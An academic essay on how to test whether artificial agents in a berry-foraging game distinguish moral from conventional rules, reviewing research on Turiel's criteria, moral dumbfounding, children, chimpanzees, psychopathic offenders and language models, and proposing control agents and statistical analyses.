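An agent that couldn't state reasons would be missing less if stated reasons had little to do with how people reach their judgements. Haidt's best-known case, which Royzman and colleagues recount, is about Julie and Mark, college-age siblings who decide to have sex while travelling abroad. Haidt argued that readers feel a flash of revulsion, know at once that something is wrong and only then look for arguments, which seldom change the verdict. He and his colleagues used the term "moral dumbfounding" for cases where people hold on to a firm judgement but cannot find a reason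 for it.

On this view, asking people why an act is wrong mostly elicits rationalisations. How an agent acts when a victim is shielded could then be better evidence of what drives its behaviour than an explanation would be. Turiel's own research gives this some support. When he and his colleagues asked American students about incest in 1991, a substantial number said that it was wrong regardless of the law, and wrong in other countries too. They typically appealed to custom or to what is biologically or psychologically normal, rather than to harm or rights. Their criterion judgements were therefore moral, but they did not give the justifications that Turiel's theory predicts.

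However, more reflective people were less inclined to say that the siblings' kissing was wrong everywhere, so thinking seems to be related to the verdict even in a case chosen for its emotional force. *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment* (2012) reports that people who took the Cognitive Reflection Test first gave more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas, meaning that they more often favoured the best overall outcome. Haidt also chose cases without an obvious victim, so people's difficulty in explaining what is wrong with Julie and Mark's night is little reason to doubt a child who says that hitting is wrong because it hurts.

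Dumbfounded people still understand the request for a reason and try to give one, whereas an agent without language can't take part in justification at all. Haidt's cases therefore make the loss of verbal justifications less serious for an experimenter who wants to know what causes a judgement, but not for one who wants to know whether the agent regards its judgement as something it could defend to others.

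### Toddlers and chimpanzees

Researchers who study young children and animals have faced the same difficulty for decades. Royzman and colleagues list a 1990 study by Judith Smetana and Judith Braeges among those that found the basic moral–conventional distinction. But the study tested toddlers' judgements, so its participants had some language.

Evidence from children too young to interview is harder to interpret. Newborns cry when they hear another baby cry, which might be sympathy, irritation or alarm. Vaish and Tomasello describe children helping others from about one to three and enforcing social norms mainly from three to five. They consider it unclear whether children under three understand norms as agreements. A two-year-old who protests when someone breaks a game rule may not see the rule as something people could change.

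Rakoczy and Schmidt (2013), in *The Early Ontogeny of Social Norms*, are more confident about somewhat older children. They argue that young children show that they understand conventions as arbitrary, shared and tied to a context, both by following them and by enforcing them on third parties. The three-year-olds who protested at the puppets Max and Henri are an example. Children of this age can also answer simple questions, so researchers could interview them about the acts they had just protested at to see how well protest predicts criterion judgements.

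Chimpanzees cannot be interviewed, so there are no answers to compare with their behaviour. In *Chimpanzees’ Bystander Reactions to Infanticide*, Rudolf von Rohr, van Schaik and colleagues (2015) showed 17 zoo chimpanzees videos of unfamiliar chimpanzees attacking and killing an infant, hunting a monkey, fighting as adults or cracking nuts. At the first showing, they watched the infanticide for about 27 percent of the time and each of the other scenes for 6 to 8 percent. Novelty is an unlikely explanation, because infants had been killed in both of their groups before, but the animals had never seen a hunt. The infants' screams did not account for the difference either.

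Looking longer is evidence of surprise or interest, but not of disapproval. The chimpanzees showed no more signs of agitation during the infanticide video than during the others. One female, Xindra, made 88 percent of the threats at the screen and threatened most during the infanticide video. Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues call their result "the first tentative evidence" that chimpanzees are sensitive to the appropriateness of acts that do not affect them. They think it fits best with a "proto social norm", in which a bystander responds to the harm itself and not just to a cue such as a scream. They do not attribute a "collective" norm to chimpanzees, which would require awareness that the community shares the expectation.

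*No third-party punishment in chimpanzees* (Riedl, Jensen and colleagues, 2012) tested whether chimpanzees punish on behalf of others. A chimpanzee could collapse a food table to keep a thief from the stolen food. *The emergence of human prosociality* reports that chimpanzees did this when they were the victims, but that dominant ones did not when the victim was another chimpanzee, even a relative. Riedl and colleagues conclude that third-party punishment might have evolved in the human lineage. Their conclusion concerns only punishment, and a chimpanzee that leaves a thief alone may still have noticed something amiss.

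*The emergence of human prosociality* concludes more broadly that primates have nothing resembling norms, since learning and fear of retaliation are enough to explain why subordinates don't take food from dominants. *Human and nonhuman norms* mentions reports of policing, in which uninvolved chimpanzees break up fights. But such interventions are rare. In the largest observational study that *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* cites, outsiders intervened 14 times in 175 observations. *Intra-community infanticide in wild, eastern chimpanzees* describes a male seizing and eating a six-day-old infant. Three other adult females were in the party, and nobody intervened.

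Neither chimpanzee experiment included a harmless breach of a group custom, so neither tested the moral–conventional distinction. They do show that a researcher's conclusion can depend heavily on the measure. Someone who recorded only punishment would conclude that chimpanzees ignore wrongs done to others, but might conclude from looking time alone that they have a norm. If an agent predicts what it will see next, an experimenter could record its prediction error, a rough equivalent of looking time, alongside its sanctions. A large error, like a long look from a chimpanzee, would show only that the act was unexpected.

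### Interviewing language models

A language model can answer Turiel's interview questions and then control an agent in the berry world. Comparing its answers with the agent's behaviour might show how well the behavioural measures substitute for the verbal ones.

Language models produce the right kind of justification. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, GPT-4 explained why ten acts were or were not wrong. For a robbery at gunpoint, it cited the use of force and the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy, which Turiel would classify as a moral justification. However, the researchers did not ask GPT-4 whether permission or another country's customs would change its answers, so they collected justifications without criterion judgements.

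Answers about seriousness are less stable. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.2, pairs of moral violations and had them choose the worse one. If a model weighs how wrong acts are, and it chooses A as worse than B and B as worse than C, it should also choose A as worse than C. The choices fitted a single ranking in 36 of 60 sets by the more lenient of two standards, but in only 8 by the stricter one, which required at least 90 percent certainty about each pair. Reversing the order of the two acts in each pair changed the outcome in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, violations involving physical harm fell from the worst of seven kinds to the second least bad.

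When Wasson and colleagues averaged all the choices, four of the five models seemed to have a clear and similar ranking, with physical harm at the top, but they call this an artefact of averaging. People's moral choices also shift with order and framing, and the models were run with their reasoning switched off, so models that reason before answering may do better. Anyone who gives a model Turiel's questions should still vary their order and report the separate answers as well as the average.

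There is little evidence on whether models act as they speak. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models. Of these, 66 used fixed test cases and only two had models make choices in an unfolding scenario. Snoswell and colleagues maintain that models' moral understanding far exceeds their moral behaviour, but they base this on other research, not their own measurements. The NormGym experiments give small-scale support for this gap, since training a model only to judge other agents' moves did not make its own conduct compliant. Those rules were all arbitrary, though, so the gap could be wider or narrower for rules against harm.

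Language models are hard to use as a bridge mainly because they learned from human writing, a point *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021) makes in its title. That writing probably includes Turiel's own examples, along with explanations of the expected answers. A model that says wearing pajamas is fine if the teacher permits it, but hitting is not, may be repeating what it has read. Children hear a good deal of moral talk too, but Turiel claimed that they can work out that hitting is wrong from seeing and feeling its effects. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), which applies Kohlberg's stages to models, notes that they have no childhood. A model's correct answer cannot support a claim like Turiel's about the model.

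What a model picks up from human text can differ between languages. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compared language models' moral ratings of the same scenarios in nine languages. When the scenarios were ambiguous, ratings of predatory officials and betrayal within organisations were markedly harsher in Danish and Japanese than in Hindi and Bengali. The paper relates this difference to levels of corruption where the languages are spoken, although this analysis was exploratory. If a model's rating changes with the language of the question, it is hard to say which rating is the model's own.

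An experimenter can make it harder for a model to rely on answers it has read by changing the familiar examples. In one story, a child might push another off a swing to save her from a falling branch. In another, wearing pajamas to school might set off a classmate's severe allergy. A model that matches stock examples to stock answers should get both wrong. A stronger test would use invented acts. The model would learn only by playing a game that "glimming" takes 20 points from a neighbour and that "torving" harms nobody, and then answer Turiel's questions about both. It could not have read the answers, but it could still draw on everything it had read about harm in general.

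The interview and the behavioural test should use separate copies of the model after the same training, because a model that has just called glimming wrong may refrain from it only to stay consistent. Another two copies should do both, in opposite orders, to show how much the interview influences conduct. The model would also need something to gain from glimming, since otherwise its restraint would be weak evidence that it acts on its stated judgement.

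People should play the same game as the agents. *Doing the right thing for the right reason* recommends its behavioural method partly because researchers could also apply it to humans and compare the results directly. They could pay human players for their points, remove the enforcers halfway through and then ask Turiel's questions about each berry. Suppose that a third of those who said eating the black berry was wrong had eaten it once nobody could punish them. An agent that ate it would then have behaved like many people who do make the moral judgement, so failing the behavioural test would be much weaker evidence that the agent doesn't make it.

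## Reading the four measures together

An agent can pass any one of the four tests for the wrong reason. An agent acting out of habit keeps obeying a harm rule after the enforcers leave, and an agent protecting itself may punish harmful acts more severely than harmless ones. Agents can also pass by chance. If selfish agents take four independent tests, each with a 5 percent risk of a false positive, they have a 19 percent chance of passing at least one.

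An experimenter also has to read the results together because Turiel used the criteria to identify moral judgements, and one of the main arguments that they can do this assumes that the criteria normally occur together.

### Moral judgement as a natural kind

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kelly and colleagues sketched a defence of Turiel's criteria that resembles the philosopher Hilary Putnam's account of "natural kinds" like gold and water. Putnam argued that science discovers the essential features of such kinds by starting with obvious samples, which people can recognise before they know what those features are, and working out what the samples have in common. Psychologists would likewise start with clear cases of moral judgement, such as those about hitting and stealing, and look for properties that most of them share and most non-moral judgements lack. If they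 found a cluster of such properties, they could propose that a psychological law links them and that they are what makes a judgement moral. Turiel's criteria, which he borrowed from philosophers as a definition, would then also be a discovery about moral judgement.

Kumar (2015) develops this defence in *Moral judgment as a natural kind*. He argues that people think of moral wrongs as serious, general, independent of authority and objective. He allows exceptions, which is reasonable because a member of a kind can lack a typical feature, as a three-legged cat does, but this makes the claim harder to refute.

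Kelly and Stich (2008), in *Two Theories About the Cognitive Architecture Underlying Morality*, describe a kind of mind that would produce the cluster by storing moral and conventional rules separately, along with general information about each kind. Someone who stores the rule against hitting as moral will then answer all of Turiel's questions about it as they would for any moral rule. Kelly and Stich contrast this with a theory by Sripada and Stich, in which people have a single store of norms absorbed from their community. Every norm in the store motivates people to comply and to punish violators, whatever the authorities say, but norms differ in scope and seriousness. A norm could be independent of authority and still apply only to unmarried men. On this theory, answers to Turiel's questions could occur in almost any combination.

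### Where people's answers come apart

Kelly and Stich favour the second theory because of studies that tested transgressions other than schoolyard ones. In the 2007 study, Kelly and colleagues recruited 1,635 adults online. Each participant read a story about a harmful or shocking act, said whether it was OK and rated how bad it was from 0 to 9, and then answered the same questions about an altered version. Six of the nine pairs of stories varied whether an authority or a rule prohibited the act.

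| Act | Said it was OK when prohibited | Said it was OK when not prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Physically abusing military trainees | 9% | 58% |
| Hitting | 14% | 52% |
| A teacher spanking a disruptive pupil | 5% | 44% |
| Whipping a drunken sailor | 6% | 22% |
| Abusing prisoners | 1% | 15% |
| Pulling hair | 4% | 14% |

Two other pairs varied when or where the act took place. Many participants accepted the whipping of a sailor 300 years ago but not in 2004. Slavery was accepted by 11 percent for ancient Greece and Rome and by 7 percent for the American South.

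These results show that harm does not guarantee the moral pattern of answers, but they are less clear evidence that the criteria diverge. Each participant saw only one pair of stories, so nobody answered both the authority question and the generality question. In four of the six authority pairs, most participants still rejected the act when nobody prohibited it. Critics also objected that several stories presented harm as training or punishment, which many participants may have considered justified. *Folk Moral Objectivism* supports this objection, because its participants were much more likely to call a harmful act objectively wrong when it was unjust.

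Other studies show more directly that the criteria can separate:

| Who judged what | Wrong whatever the authority says? | Wrong elsewhere too? | Was harm the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthodox Jewish children on several religious rules | Yes | No | The rules did not concern harm |
| American students on disgusting table manners | Yes | No | No, they cited disgust |
| American students on incest | Yes, for many | Yes, for many | Usually not |
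| Berniūnas's participants on taboo acts | Often yes | Often yes | No, they considered many of the acts harmless |

The first row comes from Nucci and Turiel's study of religious children. Its label depends on whose authority the interviewer means, because most of the young people in that study thought God's word made a difference to such rules. We would expect this result from Sripada and Stich's theory if the norm binds only members of a group.

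Turiel and his colleagues accepted that their criteria would classify many of the judgements about incest as moral. They still chose to reserve the word "moral" for clearer cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets this as only a choice of terminology. But if researchers can relabel exceptions after seeing the answers, no result could count against the cluster. Experimenters who test agents should therefore decide which rules are harm rules before the tests begin.

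Some apparent exceptions disappear once researchers know what participants believe. Shweder's Hindu participants condemned a son who ate chicken the day after his father's death. Turiel and his colleagues pointed out that people in this community believed the meal would keep the father's soul from salvation, so the participants did see a victim. Haidt tried to exclude such beliefs by asking whether anyone was hurt by acts such as having sex with a dead chicken before cooking it. Poorer participants in all three cities he studied were more likely to treat these acts as moral violations, and social class made much more difference than location. But Haidt did not ask about authority, so his study cannot show whether judgements on that criterion follow the same pattern as the others. Berniūnas and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they asked about harm, authority and generality, using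 stories that included defecating in a Buddhist temple and eating a pet dog that a car had run over.

Nisan found the opposite problem among children in traditional Arab villages in Israel. The children's answers fit most of the moral pattern for every violation he asked about, including mixed-sex bathing and calling a teacher by his first name. The criteria agreed with each other, but they did not separate harmful acts from harmless ones. A test on agents therefore has to show both that the scores agree and that they correctly separate moral rules from conventional ones.

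Stich, in *The quest for the boundaries of morality* (2018), bets that "moral judgement" will turn out to cover several natural kinds. The encyclopedia, which he helped to write, more cautiously calls it an open question whether the natural-kind defence succeeds.

### Less wrong or no longer wrong

Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, answered some of the objections to the 2007 study. They interviewed 237 adults in five small-scale societies, a Ukrainian village and urban California. The seven stories described clear injustices, such as a man beating his wife without provocation or cheating a stranger at market. Participants rated each act on a five-point scale from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". They then rated it again, supposing that a local authority had said it was not bad, that it had happened long ago,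 or that it had happened in a distant society.

In all seven societies, people judged the acts less harshly when they were long ago or far away. An authority's approval had a significant effect in four societies. Fessler and colleagues expected these effects because they think moral condemnation evolved to serve people's interests in their own community, where it can improve a person's reputation and deter offenders.

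Piazza and Sousa (2016), in *When injustice is at stake, moral judgements are not parochial*, reanalysed the same answers. When participants had called an act bad, they still called it bad in 77 to 98 percent of responses, depending on the society and the question. In every society, most responses did not become milder. Piazza and Sousa take this to support Turiel, whose criterion is whether an act is still wrong, not whether it is equally wrong.

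In *Moral parochialism misunderstood* (2016), Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues replied that they had never predicted that people would accept distant wrongs. The direction of the changes matters more. Participants whose judgements became milder outnumbered those whose judgements became harsher by more than four to one when an authority approved, nine to one for the distant past and eleven to one for a distant society. Piazza and Sousa's figures imply a smaller ratio in the same direction, roughly three to one overall.

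In *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm*, Holbrook, Yoon and colleagues (2022) later presented six of the stories to 69 people in Los Angeles and 52 in Seoul. They used a finer scale, on which 1 meant "extremely bad" and 5 meant "neither good nor bad".

| Version of the story | Los Angeles | Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.98 | 2.01 |
| Local leaders approve | 2.43 | 2.38 |
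| Distant society | 2.23 | 2.61 |
| Distant past | 2.31 | 2.64 |

All the changes from the original were significant, but every average was still well on the bad side of 5, so both camps can be right about the data. The order of the effects also differed between the cities. Approval softened people's judgements most in Los Angeles and least in Seoul, which would be surprising if authority and generality always varied together.

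Agents can also be scored with either a yes-or-no measure or a graded one. An agent with an other-regarding weight of 0.1 gains 2 points from an unpunished 4-point berry that takes 20 points from a victim, so it eats the berry and fails the authority test. With the graded fines described earlier, the same agent would choose a fine of 2 points for that harm and 6 points for a harm of 40, and so pass the seriousness test. It would seem to have one criterion without the other, although a single weight explains both results. Graded scores prevent this mistake. With a weight of 0.3, the agent demands 6 extra points before it does the harm, and its fines are 6 and 18 points. With a weight of 0.1, all three figures are a third as large.

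### Five simple agents

Before interpreting an unknown agent's results, an experimenter should know what much simpler agents would do. Five are useful for comparison:

- A sanction-follower obeys a rule only while it expects punishment.
- A creature of habit avoids whatever brought punishment during training.
- A group imitator eats and punishes as the agents around it do.
- A self-protector expects victims to fire back and offenders to harm it next.
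- A harm-averse agent gives other agents' losses a weight of 0.3.

Suppose the sanction-follower can see when enforcement has ended. In the authority test, the other agents keep obeying both rules. In the generality test, the locals in the tolerant group eat purple and black berries freely. Victims can no longer fire and a barrier protects the agent from offenders, but the agent knows neither fact at first. Where a cell gives two results, the first is for the frozen test and the second for settled behaviour in the relearning test.

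| Agent | Authority: enforcement ends | Generality: move to the tolerant group | Seriousness: the victim's loss grows | Reasons: the victim becomes immune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanction-follower | Breaks both rules | Breaks both rules | Never fines | No change |
| Creature of habit | Keeps both, then breaks both | Keeps both, then breaks both | Usual fine, then none | No change |
| Group imitator | Keeps both | Breaks both | Copies others' fines | No change |
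| Self-protector | Keeps only the harm rule, then breaks both | Keeps only the harm rule, then breaks both | Higher fine, then none | Gives in sooner, then no change |
| Harm-averse agent | Keeps only the harm rule | Keeps only the harm rule | Higher fine | Gives in sooner |

In the frozen tests, no single column separates all five agents. Adding the relearning results lets the authority column separate them, but only because the group imitator's companions keep obeying both rules. If the companions gradually stopped, the imitator's authority results would match those of the creature of habit, since both agents keep both rules in the frozen authority test. The frozen generality test still distinguishes them because, of the two, only the imitator copies its new neighbours.

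The self-protector and the harm-averse agent give the same results on all four measures, so the frozen tests cannot separate them. By the value formula, a selfish agent should leave a harmful berry alone if victims fire back more than about 11 percent of the time. A shielded victim loses nothing and has no reason to fire, so the self-protector, like the harm-averse agent, gives in sooner when the victim has a shield. Only relearning can separate them, and only if victims cannot retaliate. If victims still can, the self-protector will pass all four tests for as long as the experiment runs.

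Relearning alone is not enough either. After relearning, the sanction-follower, the creature of habit and the self-protector all break both rules. This shows that harm to victims does not in itself deter any of them, but relearning also removes the evidence of why each one had obeyed. The frozen tests therefore have to come first, on copies of the same networks.

An agent built on Sripada and Stich's theory would show another profile. If complying with a stored norm were rewarding in itself, the agent would keep obeying the arbitrary rule after enforcement had ended, even after relearning. Whether it obeyed the rule in another group would depend on the scope stored with the rule. If the rule applied only at home, the agent's results would resemble the Orthodox Jewish children's answers.

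### Populations, rules and clusters

As with the authority-independence score, the unit of analysis should be the independently trained population. Each of Köster and colleagues' conditions with rules had 15 populations of 12 agents. If the members of each population behaved almost identically, treating them as 180 independent agents would understate the uncertainty by a factor of about 3.5.

Each population also needs several rules of each type. With only one harm rule and one arbitrary rule, any two measures that differ between them will be perfectly correlated, since two points always lie on a line. Six of each would be a reasonable minimum. The harm rules should cover different kinds of harm, such as taking points, slowing a neighbour down or blocking its path to food. Otherwise, a cluster might reflect only one familiar kind of harm. A few prudential rules would show whether agents group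 harm to others with harm to themselves.

The experimenter would then give every rule in every population four scores:

- the authority-independence score;
- the same score after a move to another group;
- the average fine per violation the agents could have punished;
- the drop in the price at which agents give in when nobody can be hurt.

For the arbitrary rules, the last score comes from adding an immune bystander, which should make no difference.

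For each measure, a simple analysis subtracts the average score for arbitrary rules from the average for harm rules in each population, then tests whether the difference is reliably above zero. With 15 populations, this test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.78 standard deviations. But finding a difference on all four measures would not show that the criteria form a cluster, because one subset of harm rules might produce the authority result and another the generality result.

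To test for a cluster, the experimenter could hide the labels and have a computer divide the 12 rules into two groups of six by their scores. There are 462 possible divisions, so a perfect match with the harm and arbitrary rules would be unlikely by chance. The experimenter could then check whether the same division appears in the other populations and when each measure is used alone. If authority and generality divide the rules differently, the agents resemble the people whose answers on different criteria disagreed.

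Correlating two measures across populations would show whether populations with a strong distinction on one also have a strong distinction on the other, but 15 populations are too few. With 15, a correlation has to exceed about 0.51 to be significant, and an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.4 would require around 47. Noise in the scores also lowers the correlations. If half of the variation in each score is random, two measures of the same thing will correlate at only about 0.5. Splitting each test into two halves and comparing them would show how noisy each score is.

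According to the natural-kind defence, a law links the criteria, which is a stronger claim than that they correlate. With agents, an experimenter can test for such a link by changing one score and checking whether the others change too. For example, extra practice with an arbitrary rule might raise that rule's authority-independence score. If the rule also became more general and drew higher fines, something would seem to connect the measures. If only the authority-independence score rose, the measures could reflect separate habits that usually develop together.

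Sackris thinks that how people conceive of a norm depends more on the context in which they consider it than on its content. To see whether this holds for the agents, the experimenter could repeat the tests with scarce food, different companions and different scenery. If these changes affected the scores more than the type of rule did, that would support his view.

### Finding what the designer put in

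An obvious objection to testing harm-averse agents is that the experiment is circular, because the tests detect a concern for others that the designer wrote into the reward. The clustering of the scores is circular too. The weight such an agent gives to other agents' losses sets both how much doing harm lowers its reward and the size of the fines, so the scores must rise and fall together.

Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, show that a designer can supply a moral concern directly through rewards. Their four agents forage for berries, which they can eat or throw to one another. An agent gains an extra 0.4 points when its action improves the well-being of the worst-off agent, and loses 0.4 when it could have done so but did something else. The worst-off agents fared better in these groups than in groups without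 the added reward and penalty. To avoid an obvious result, the researchers gave agents in the Rawlsian groups lower rewards from the environment than the comparison agents. This makes the comparison fairer, but the designers still supplied the concern for the worst-off.

Agents of this kind are useful for calibrating the tests because the experimenter knows how much they weigh others' interests. The experimenter could train populations with other-regarding weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 and see whether the tests recover these numbers. If the tests cannot distinguish 0.3 from 0, a negative result for an unknown agent is uninformative. If the tests detect concern in agents with a weight of 0, something is wrong with the controls.

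Woodgate and colleagues' agents would make a harder calibration test because their extra term makes taking points from a well-off agent no worse than eating a harmless berry, as long as the victim doesn't become the worst off. A good set of tests should distinguish such an agent from one whose extra term counts every loss equally. The experimenter could also calibrate the cluster analysis by building some agents with two separate stores of rules and others with one, as in the theories that Kelly and Stich compare.

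A discovery would require agents trained without a reward term for the welfare of others. An agent rewarded only for its own points has no direct reason to spare a victim, but it might have an indirect one. If a robbed neighbour stops planting berries that everyone eats, robbery also reduces the robber's own points, and agents may learn to avoid it for that reason. A test would therefore need a victim whose loss cannot affect the agent. For example, agents could be given a new lever that takes points from a stranger who plants nothing. If they refused to pull it, training would have produced a concern for others that nobody wrote into the reward.

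The relearning test is biased against such agents. They get no reward for sparing the stranger, so further training should eventually remove the restraint, and losing it would not show that they never had it. The evidence would have to come from frozen tests, which can separate concern for victims from self-protection only if the agents can tell that a victim is harmless to them. For that, they would need to have learned that some sign, such as a particular badge, marks agents that cannot fire. They would also need to have learned which agents plant, so that the experimenter could rule out the possibility that they spare the victim because they mistakenly expect future food.

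### Offenders who condemned everything

How a researcher asks the question can also change the result. In 1995, James Blair gave a version of Turiel's task to ten psychopathic offenders and ten other offenders, all charged with murder or manslaughter. The second group distinguished moral from conventional violations, as people usually do, but the psychopathic offenders treated them alike. Blair concluded that the psychopathic offenders had failed to develop a separate understanding of morality.

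Philosophers relied heavily on this small study, which Sackris found had 1,830 citations on Google Scholar. The offenders erred by treating conventional violations like moral ones. *Psychopaths and blame* explains that they tended to say no violation was acceptable, whoever permitted it, which made them look more moral than ordinary adults on the conventional acts. Neil Levy nevertheless inferred that psychopaths see all offences as merely conventional and that they may not be morally responsible for what they do.

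Prisoners may treat moral and conventional violations alike because they see no difference between them, or because they are trying to seem reformed. Aharoni and colleagues used a forced-choice format that discouraged strategic answers, and found no link between task performance and total psychopathy scores. They concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong. Their sample of 109 was also much larger than Blair's, which had ten people in each group and could reliably reveal only a very large difference, of about 1.3 standard deviations.

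However, a prisoner could perform well on a forced choice by knowing which acts other people consider moral violations, without sharing their view. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that tried to separate this knowledge from personal judgement by asking some participants whether they personally found an action acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggested that both personal standards and knowledge of society's standards play a part in the link between psychopathy and responses to moral dilemmas.

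The format matters for agents in the same way. While enforcers punish half of all violations, the simple learner from the authority test, with an inverse temperature of 0.3 and a weight of 0.3 on others' losses, values a harmless forbidden berry at −13.5 and a harmful one at −19.5. If it meets the berries one at a time, it leaves the harmless one alone 98 percent of the time and the harmful one more than 99 percent of the time, so it seems to treat them alike. If it has to eat one of the two, it chooses the harmless berry 86 percent of the time, whereas a selfish learner chooses each equally often.

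But a forced choice can also make a trivial concern look like a strong one. An agent with a weight of 0.01 that always takes the more valuable option will choose the harmless berry every time. Without enforcers, it would still take 20 points from a neighbour for any berry worth more than 0.2.
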